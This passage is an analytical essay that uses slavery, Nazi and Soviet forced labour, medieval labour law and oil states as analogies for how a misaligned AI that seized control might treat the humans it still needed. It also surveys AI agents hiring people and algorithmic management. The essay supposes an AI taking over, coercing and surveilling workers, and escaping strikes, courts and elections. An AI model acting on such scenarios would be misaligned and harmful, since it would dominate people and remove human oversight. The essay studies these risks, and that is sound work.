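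Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, which made it harder for planters to replace enslaved workers who died. Planters had already begun offering mothers rewards and lighter work as the campaign against the trade grew, and the ban gave them a stronger reason to do so. Jamaica's slave population still fell from about 350,000 in 1808 to 310,000 in 1834. Sugar was still exhausting to grow, tropical diseases were common, and many of those who had arrived as adults were growing old. Planters wanted more children to survive, but they would not give up sugar or shorten the working hours that were killing the parents.

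Traders landed only about 390,000 captives on the North American mainland, yet nearly four million slaves lived in the United States by 1860. This growth began long before the country banned imports of captives in 1808, so the ban can't be its main cause. Growing tobacco and cotton was less deadly than growing sugar, and more women survived to have children. The law made those children the owner's property, and their prices rose as cotton spread, so owners had a strong financial reason to keep them alive.

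But this did not make them freer. Traders and migrating owners moved roughly a million people from the older slave states to the cotton lands further south and west, often separating them from their families. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that a market in slaves makes them worse off even apart from the separations, because the most productive employers pay the highest prices and also use the most force.

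An AI that took control tomorrow could replace a miner who died with an adult someone else had raised, as Jamaican planters could while slave ships were still arriving. If it let everyone but its workers die, it would be more like an American slave owner after the 1808 import ban, with a reason to look after its workers' children. It would have that reason only if it expected to need workers in twenty years.

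### Forced labour in Nazi Germany

The German army captured more than three million Soviet soldiers in 1941 and left most of them to die of hunger, cold and disease, or shot them. Nazi leaders expected to win quickly and saw no need for so many prisoners. In late October, with the war dragging on, Hitler agreed to use the prisoners as workers, but by then most of those still alive were too weak. In February 1942 a senior labour official complained that 3.9 million Soviet prisoners had been available and only 1.1 million were left.

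Germany needed labour, but its leaders recognised this too late. An AI could make the same mistake if it overestimated what its robots could do.

The need for labour did later keep some people alive. By the summer of 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion. At the end of 1942 the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, noticed that about 136,000 prisoners had arrived in recent months and about 70,000 had died. It ordered camp doctors to reduce the number of deaths. By the SS's own figures, the monthly death rate fell from about 10 per cent in December 1942 to below 3 per cent the following August. Those figures exclude the Jews whom the SS murdered on arrival at the extermination camps.

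Even then, individual prisoners were easy to replace. The SS hired them out to companies by the day, and a company could send back a prisoner who was too weak to work and ask for another. About 60,000 people passed through Mittelbau-Dora, where prisoners built V-2 rockets underground, and about 20,000 of them died. The men who dug the tunnels generally died faster than the men who assembled rockets, who needed training and handled delicate parts. This is roughly what Fenoaltea's theory predicts, although assembly workers were still hanged for suspected sabotage.

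The leaders of the Łódź ghetto in occupied Poland tried to save its Jewish residents by making them useful to the Germans. Its workshops produced uniforms and other goods for the German army, and the ghetto outlasted every other large ghetto in Poland. But in September 1942 the Germans deported about 15,000 people they considered unable to work, mostly young children, the old and the sick, and murdered them. In August 1944, as the Soviet army approached, they sent most of the remaining residents, including the workers, to Auschwitz.

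For many other Jewish workers, being useful did not even delay their deaths. In September 1942 the German commander in occupied Poland, Curt von Gienanth, protested that removing skilled Jewish workers would hurt war production, and he lost his post. In November 1943, after prisoners had revolted at two extermination camps, the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers in two days, even though it had factories for them to work in and nobody to replace them.

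The Nazis' hatred of Jews explains why they wanted to kill people whose work they needed, and there is no reason to expect a misaligned AI to share that hatred. But an AI without hatred could have the same reason to fear that its workers would revolt. The shootings show that a regime can act on that fear even during a labour shortage.

### Camp mines in the Soviet Union

Soviet prisoners dug gold in Kolyma, coal at Vorkuta and nickel ore at Norilsk, which were so cold and remote that few people would go voluntarily. The state needed their labour, and it tied their food to their output. A prisoner who missed his target received less bread, became weaker and fell further short the next day.

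How easily the camps could replace a prisoner depended on how many people the police were arresting. Many new prisoners arrived during the mass arrests of 1937 and 1938, and the recorded death rate rose from about 3 per cent in 1937 to about 9 per cent in 1938. By the early 1950s it was around 1 per cent, and the camps had begun to pay wages and shorten sentences for good work, because officials found that hungry prisoners with nothing to gain produced very little. The recorded death rates are probably too low, since camps often released people who were about to die.

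The war years don't fit this pattern. There was a severe labour shortage in 1942, yet about a quarter of the prisoners in the labour camps died that year, more than in any other year on record. Germany had overrun much of the country's best farmland, and the state gave what food it had to soldiers and free workers first. A master who needs workers may still let them starve if there is a more pressing use for the food. An AI that was short of electricity or transport could make a similar choice.

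Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, was a prisoner at a Kolyma gold mine in 1939. He nearly died there of scurvy and exhaustion. The secret police then brought him back to Moscow and put him in a prison design office, where engineers had decent food and beds. He was worth far more to the state as a rocket engineer than as a miner, but it didn't release him until 1944.

### Wages after the Black Death

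The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed between a third and a half of the population. The survivors were hard to replace because nobody could import new peasants and children took years to grow up. Landowners responded much as Domar's theory predicts. A royal order of 1349 and a law of 1351 were meant to hold wages at their old level, and people who refused to work at that rate could be imprisoned.

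The laws slowed the rise in wages but did not stop it. By the mid-fifteenth century, an English labourer's pay bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague, and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. In the standard explanation, which VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes, the deaths left farms empty and gave peasants somewhere else to go.

Runaway peasants still needed a landowner to take them in. Domar suspects that landowners who had lost most of their peasants were glad to do so, while those who had lost few wanted a ban on movement. The landowners could not unite behind strict enforcement, and the government's attempts at it were half-hearted.

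The same thing could happen if a few people owned an AI-run economy and competed for electricians. An owner with a failing power plant might hire another owner's workers. A single AI in control of everything would have no rival to hire its workers away. Several AIs with different goals might compete for workers, or they might agree not to, and they could probably monitor that agreement better than medieval landlords could.

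### From employee to livestock

"Keeping people alive as workers" could mean very different lives. The usual labels differ mainly in whether workers may leave, whether someone can sell them, and who decides about children.

| Status | Can they leave? | Can someone sell them? | Who decides about children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free employee | Yes, at the cost of the wage | No | They do |
| Dependant, who lives on another's support | Often, but they lose the support | No | Usually they do |
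| Serf | No, without the lord's permission | Often only with the land | They do, but the lord may control marriage |
| Slave | No | Yes | The owner can interfere and owns the children |
| Domesticated animal | No | Yes | The owner, who also chooses the mates |

Real cases don't fit the table's rows neatly. Custom protected many western European serfs from sudden changes in what they owed, whereas some Russian landowners sold serfs without land, much as slaves were sold. A free employee whose only possible employer is an AI may be no more able to leave than a serf. Butler's horses and dogs belong in the last row, as would people whom an AI bred for their usefulness.

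Dependants, who include most children and many old people, need not work. If machines did everything, anyone an AI or its owners chose to support would be a dependant. Such people could live very comfortably, but their position would not necessarily be secure.

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that a comfortable life of this kind can still be unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices whenever he likes and no one can hold him to account, even if he never interferes. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could start giving them at any time.

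Pettit later illustrated this with Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do nearly anything she wants. But under the law and customs of the 1870s he could forbid almost any of it, so she has to keep him happy. Pettit argues that she isn't free to do even the things he allows.

The rival view is that people are unfree only when someone actually interferes with them, or probably will. On that view, Nora loses little freedom if her husband will certainly never interfere. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend versions of this view, argue that it explains what is wrong with most masters, since people with that much power usually do interfere, and their subjects give up many options to avoid provoking them. They think Pettit is wrong to treat a remote possibility of interference as a loss of freedom in itself.

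The disagreement matters most for an AI that treats people well. If it could reliably promise never to harm them, the rival view would count them as free. Pettit would still ask what they could do if it broke the promise. A strike that could shut it down would check its power, and so would a court that could make the human owners obey. Once robots had made strikes harmless and nobody could enforce a court's orders, people would be dominated however well they were treated.

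Even people who doubt Pettit's definition have a more practical reason to worry about unchecked power, because a master's kindness usually depends on circumstances, and workers who can't leave have no protection when those change. Within a single month, the residents of Łódź lost whatever protection their work had given them.

### Cheap watching and careful repairs

AI would probably make coercion cheaper. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and many informers to watch 16 million people. They needed wages and housing, they couldn't listen to everyone, and some might have changed sides. An AI that could follow every camera, phone and payment would need few such people. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, this lowers *η*, the cost of coercion, which leads to more coercion and harder work.

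But surveillance alone doesn't make people work, so an AI without many robots would need human guards. Like the miners, the guards would need food and a reason to be loyal. The AI might need only a few of them if it could punish a whole town by cutting off supplies, which it could also do to break a strike. Companies already use software to supervise workers, though the workers can usually quit.

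Slavery was so cruel partly because slaveholders wanted status as well as profit, and many of them took pleasure in power, raped the women they owned or punished people out of anger. A misaligned AI would probably have none of these desires. It also wouldn't have the conscience or affection that led some owners to free their slaves, and no overseas parliament would abolish the practice, as Britain's did in its colonies. If a few people owned the AI, all these human motives, good and bad, would still be present.

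The work left to humans would be in their favour. Machines are likely to take over digging and hauling before they can repair old equipment, and repairs require care. A machine that prints patterns onto chips can cost well over $100 million, so a resentful technician could do far more damage than a slave in a Roman vineyard could. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coerced workers have little reason to learn skills that are useful only to their master, because being more useful brings more coercion. They may even have a reason to sabotage his equipment. A technician in that position might hide what she knew about a fault from the AI.

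An AI with a camera on each technician could try to divide repairs into small steps and check each one, as planters did with field work. This would work best for replacing whole modules and worst for reaching into places that neither the camera nor the technician can see. A connector that isn't fully pushed in can look the same as one that is, and only the technician touching it knows. If it works loose three months later, the AI may not be able to tell whether the technician was careless, unlucky or taking revenge.

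An AI would therefore have good reason to treat repair workers well, with better food, shorter hours and something to look forward to, but not necessarily to free them. Rome rewarded some of its slaves with freedom because it could always buy more. An AI with only a few hundred people who understood its oldest power plants could not replace them so easily, and might offer them almost any reward except freedom.

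## How are people treated where machines direct the work, or where rulers need few workers?

AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, already hire people and direct their work. These people can refuse the work, so their treatment is weak evidence of how an AI that had taken control would treat people. It shows how AI agents manage people while a company or a court can still overrule them.

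### Hiring people through RentAHuman

RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, is a website where AI agents can pay people to do tasks. The Decoder thought it was probably a joke. One early listing offered $100 for standing in a crowded place with a sign announcing that an AI had paid for it. In *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the founder claims the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, which is 4 cents per user a month.

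Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 publicly visible job listings on 20 February to measure how much work was available. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. About a third were posted through software connections meant for AI agents, though a person could have used those too.

The listings had room for 12,049 workers, but only about 1 to 2.5 per cent of the places had been filled, depending on which of the study's conflicting totals is right. One researcher tried a task that involved following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

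A reporter for the magazine WIRED did no better, earning nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He offered himself at $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic, and when he hesitated it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. A human boss would probably have given up sooner, because sending another message takes a person more time than it takes software.

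By the end of May, most of the customers still seemed to be human. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings that offered real tasks, nearly all of them on RentAHuman. The sites labelled the customer as human in 676 and as an agent or bot in 72. These labels are unreliable. In February, RentAHuman had labelled the customer as human in 300 of its 303 listings, including every one that came through the agents' connections, so a worker could not tell whether a human or an agent had posted a job.

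Almost half of the tasks in May involved doing something in the physical world. Many also required workers to give up some privacy. About 37 per cent required a photograph as proof, 31 per cent proof of identity, and 19 per cent repeated checks. Physical tasks made up 75 per cent of the listings labelled as coming from agents, compared with 45 per cent of those labelled as coming from humans. However, the agent-labelled listings came from only 20 customer names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

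Nobody knows who is responsible if one of these jobs goes wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of what AI agents can do, lists liability for an agent's unlawful or dangerous instructions as an open question. Courts don't treat an AI agent as a person that can be sued, so an injured worker would have to find and sue whoever set it up.

If the website's count is right, it had about 45 registered workers for each place in February. Signing up is free, and many were probably just curious. Even so, an AI that needed people for simple tasks would not have to offer much to recruit them.

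### Andon Labs' shop and café

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, gives AI agents real businesses to run. On 1 April 2026 it opened a shop called Andon Market, managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The founders gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 people with the camera off. The company said Luna hired staff because she "knew that she needed them", according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the staff greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

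The company is the legal employer. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs guarantees the workers' pay and that they have full legal protection.

Luna was a lenient manager. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Andon Labs then told Luna to look up its rules and judge whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. In July an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

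The business magazine Success says that Luna changed the staff handbook after seeing an employee looking at a phone on security footage during a quiet hour, and that it set women's pay $2 an hour below a man's. With so few employees, a difference in experience could explain the pay gap as easily as bias could.

Andon Labs has a café in Stockholm where people make the coffee and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, handles hiring and stock (PBS's *The barista is human* (2026)). Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. They later set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for its strangest purchases (Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026)). One barista said the pay was good but complained about his right to disconnect from work (Nova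 News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). By May the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left (Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026)).

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees little purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs, and much of what outsiders know about the shop comes from the company. Luna's leniency is also poor evidence of kindness, because the AI manager forgot its own policy. An agent with a better memory might have dismissed the same worker months earlier. The staff's security comes from Andon Labs, which pays them whatever Luna does and can reverse its decisions.

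### Warehouses and delivery apps

Far more people work under simpler software that assigns their tasks, times them or sets their pay, which researchers call algorithmic management. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms for *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025). About 90 per cent of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. The OECD's definition is broad and includes programs that draw up shift rotas.

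Some of the best evidence on injuries comes from Amazon's warehouses. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, compares official injury records from warehouses with and without robots. The robotic warehouses had about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more minor ones. Robots carry the shelves to workers, who walk and lift less but repeat the same movements at a faster pace. Amazon chose which warehouses got robots, so other differences between the buildings could explain part of the result.

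Amazon helps set the pace of work alongside its robots by deciding how many items a worker must handle and what happens to those who fall behind. A December 2024 US Senate committee report describes an internal Amazon study that linked speed to injuries and recommended easing the discipline for slow work. According to the report, executives rejected the recommendation, partly because they feared it would hurt productivity. Amazon says the study's analysis was faulty and the company's injury rates have fallen. If the committee is right, Amazon could have used the same tracking software to enforce a safer pace.

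The software that directs delivery and taxi drivers often sets their pay too. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had used their legal right to request their data. In 2023 Uber began varying fares and drivers' pay separately from trip to trip. Average hourly earnings before costs then fell from over £22 to just over £19, after adjusting for inflation, and the typical share of the fare that Uber kept rose from 25 to 29 per cent. The drivers volunteered for the study, and other things changed over the same period, including the number of drivers looking for work.

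For *The Gig Trap* (2025), Human Rights Watch surveyed a non-random sample of 127 drivers and delivery workers in Texas. After expenses, their median earnings were $5.12 an hour including tips, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The companies can pay so little partly because American law generally treats these workers as self-employed. An app makes it easier to change pay without warning, but the companies themselves fought for that legal status.

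A pay law in Seattle shows how much control delivery apps keep even when a government intervenes. From January 2024 the city set a minimum payment for each delivery but didn't regulate how many deliveries each driver got. Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak found in *Delivering Higher Pay?* (2025) that base pay per delivery rose sharply, but tips fell and established drivers got fewer jobs. Those drivers spent more time waiting unpaid, and their monthly earnings didn't change.

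Experiments can separate the effect of software from the choices of an employer. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) asked students to think up ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI appeared to monitor them. Both monitors gave the same feedback. More than 30 per cent of the students under the AI criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7 per cent of those under a person. The students under the AI also came up with fewer ideas. People seem to feel less free under a machine even when it gives the same feedback as a person, though a short task for students can't show whether they would get used to it.

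Similar technology affects workers differently when they have more power. Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady studied call centres in Germany and Norway, where employee representatives had negotiated limits on the use of data about individual workers. Managers had software that could monitor each person closely, but they needed the representatives' agreement to use it that way.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

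Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that being needed gives people this kind of power over whole societies as well as single workplaces. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, spending and protesting. The other reason is that these institutions depend on human work, taxes and cooperation, so they suffer if they neglect the people who provide them.

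AI could remove one reason governments have to treat people well and then weaken another. A government that lives off taxes on wages gains when its people are healthy, educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would gain more by building power plants for them than by investing in its people. Governments also depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders to shoot protesters or rig an election. Machines that did these jobs might never refuse.

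The losses could reinforce one another. As wages fell, people would have less money to influence what companies made. Companies would have more money for lobbying, and AI systems would write more of the news and entertainment that shape how people vote. This could happen without any AI rebelling. A firm that replaces its accountants and a ministry that replaces its clerks may each be acting sensibly, but together such decisions could leave people unable to correct the result.

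One objection is that if everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, people could see the danger coming and vote against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer this kind of hope by arguing that competition would make it hard to act on, since a country that kept people in charge might fall behind one that didn't. That is plausible for armies and export industries, but less so for pensions or courts, which a rich country can afford to run in its own way.

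The paper explains how such a decline could happen, but it has little data on how strongly governments respond to needing their people less. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test.

### States that live off oil

An oilfield can fund a government while employing few people. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, made a profit of about $106 billion in 2024, or around $1.4 million for each of its roughly 75,000 employees. According to the theory of the political resource curse, governments with this kind of income become less democratic and less accountable. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AI could have the same effect on governments everywhere.

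The political scientist Michael Ross gave the theory much of its modern form in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the ones that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and the Middle East's history. He suggested that rulers use oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. People in these countries may also never move into the industrial and office jobs that would help them organise.

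But weak government may itself cause reliance on oil, by keeping other industries from developing. Kevin Tsui tried to avoid this problem by looking at oil discoveries, which depend more on geology. He estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its expected level thirty years later. Only a handful of countries have found that much.

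Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They compared each of 168 countries with its own past, in some cases back to 1800. More oil or mineral income didn't make countries less democratic over time, and in some of their tests it appeared to make them more democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments seized control of their oil in the 1970s. When they examined the later years in the same data, they found that oil income did harm democracy.

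Ross's side has the stronger argument, because the theory is about money that reaches the government. But the later period is short, and the result depends heavily on countries that were already dictatorships when the money arrived and stayed that way while others became democratic. Oil seems more likely to keep dictators in power than to bring down democracies.

Two studies within single countries give stronger evidence of cause and effect. In Brazil, the central government gives towns more money when their populations pass certain thresholds. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues found in *The Political Resource Curse* (2013) that towns just above a threshold had more corruption and less educated mayoral candidates than towns just below it. In Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Jonathan Weigel (2020) found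 that residents there were about 5 percentage points more likely than residents of other neighbourhoods to attend public meetings or submit an assessment of the government.

These results support the part of *Gradual Disempowerment* about taxes. People demand more from a government that takes their money, and officials behave worse with money from other sources. The effects are modest, and in both places the government still needed people for nearly everything else.

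Norway is the usual counter-example. It found a large oilfield in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and puts its oil income into an investment fund now worth about $2 trillion. The state's own rule is to spend only around 3 per cent of the fund each year.

When Norway found oil, it had held free elections for generations and had honest courts and a professional civil service. Its example is good evidence that strong institutions can survive half a century of oil revenue. It is weaker evidence about a country that doesn't need its people, because most Norwegian adults work and pay high taxes, and their government could not run the hospitals or the army without them.

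Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries. Rich families resist elections because they fear that poor voters will tax them, but oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich. One of his examples is Venezuela, which was a democracy from 1958 until well into the 1990s. AI wealth would help in the same way only if the state owned the AI. If the richest people owned it, any money for everyone else would have to come from them.

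### If only manual workers were needed

AI might replace lawyers, accountants and civil servants years before it could replace electricians. *Carbon Democracy* (2011), by the historian Timothy Mitchell, gives a reason for hope about such a period. He argues that coal miners and railwaymen helped win votes and welfare in Europe because they could cut off a country's energy by stopping work. Oil later weakened that power, since it flows through pipelines and needs fewer workers, most of whom work above ground where managers can watch them.

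Miners won benefits for many people outside the mines, such as old-age pensions and the vote. Electricians with unemployed parents and children might similarly strike for more than their own wages. However, Mitchell's theory is hard to test, and some countries with very little coal, such as Denmark and Switzerland, also became democracies early.

The Gulf states are a more discouraging example. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do almost all the manual work. The country could not function without them, but they can't vote or form trade unions. Until reforms in 2020, most needed their employer's permission to change jobs, and human rights groups say many still struggle to do so. Qatari citizens, whose labour the state could largely do without, get free health care, pay no income tax and often have comfortable government jobs.

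Qatar can treat its workers this way because it can replace any of them with someone from Nepal or Bangladesh. Owners of an AI economy could treat workers the same way if AI direction let them fill manual jobs with former office workers. Those workers might then live worse than people the owners supported only because they wanted to.

Qatar's citizens owe their comfort to belonging to the nation and to rulers who want their loyalty. That comfort may not be secure. Kuwait's citizens had similar benefits and an elected parliament, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. Since then the government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage.

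### Votes, ownership and courts

Democracies already look after many people whose work they don't need, most clearly pensioners, who receive large sums from working taxpayers. Politicians rarely dare to cut pensions because so many pensioners vote, and because younger voters have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

It is harder to explain why a ruler would respect an election result. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution. In their account, promising higher benefits would not have calmed people, because elites could have broken the promise once the threat had passed, while the vote was harder to take back. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen later found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions broke out nearby,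 which fits this account.

Owners guarded by robots would no longer fear crowds. Elections could continue for a long time out of habit or conviction, as they have in Norway, but they would be much easier to abolish. A misaligned AI in control would have neither the habit nor the conviction. Votes would therefore protect people best if elected governments kept command of the police and army machines, with enough people in the chain of command to refuse an illegal order.

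Owning part of the AI economy would give people an income that doesn't depend on their work. Norway's fund holds about $350,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people, so spending 3 per cent of it a year provides roughly $10,500 each. A fund that size for everyone on Earth would need about $2,800 trillion, several times the world's private wealth today. If the economy doubled every year or two, as in Binder's model, people's shares could reach that total within a decade, provided they got them before the growth happened.

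Such an income is secure only if the rules protect it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022. The next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money and that the legislature must approve it each year. But Alaskans can at least vote out legislators who pay them too little.

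The Osage Nation of Oklahoma had a stronger legal claim and less political power. It had kept the rights to the oil under its land, and by the 1920s its members were among the richest people in the world. A federal law let local courts appoint guardians, usually white, to control the money of Osage people whom officials considered incompetent, and many guardians stole from them. Other people murdered Osage for their shares of the oil. The official count was 24 deaths, but historians suspect there were many more.

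The Osage still own the minerals. In 2011, after a lawsuit that lasted more than a decade, the American government agreed to pay them $380 million for mismanaging their money. The Osage had no way to force the government to pay, and depended on its willingness to obey its own courts.
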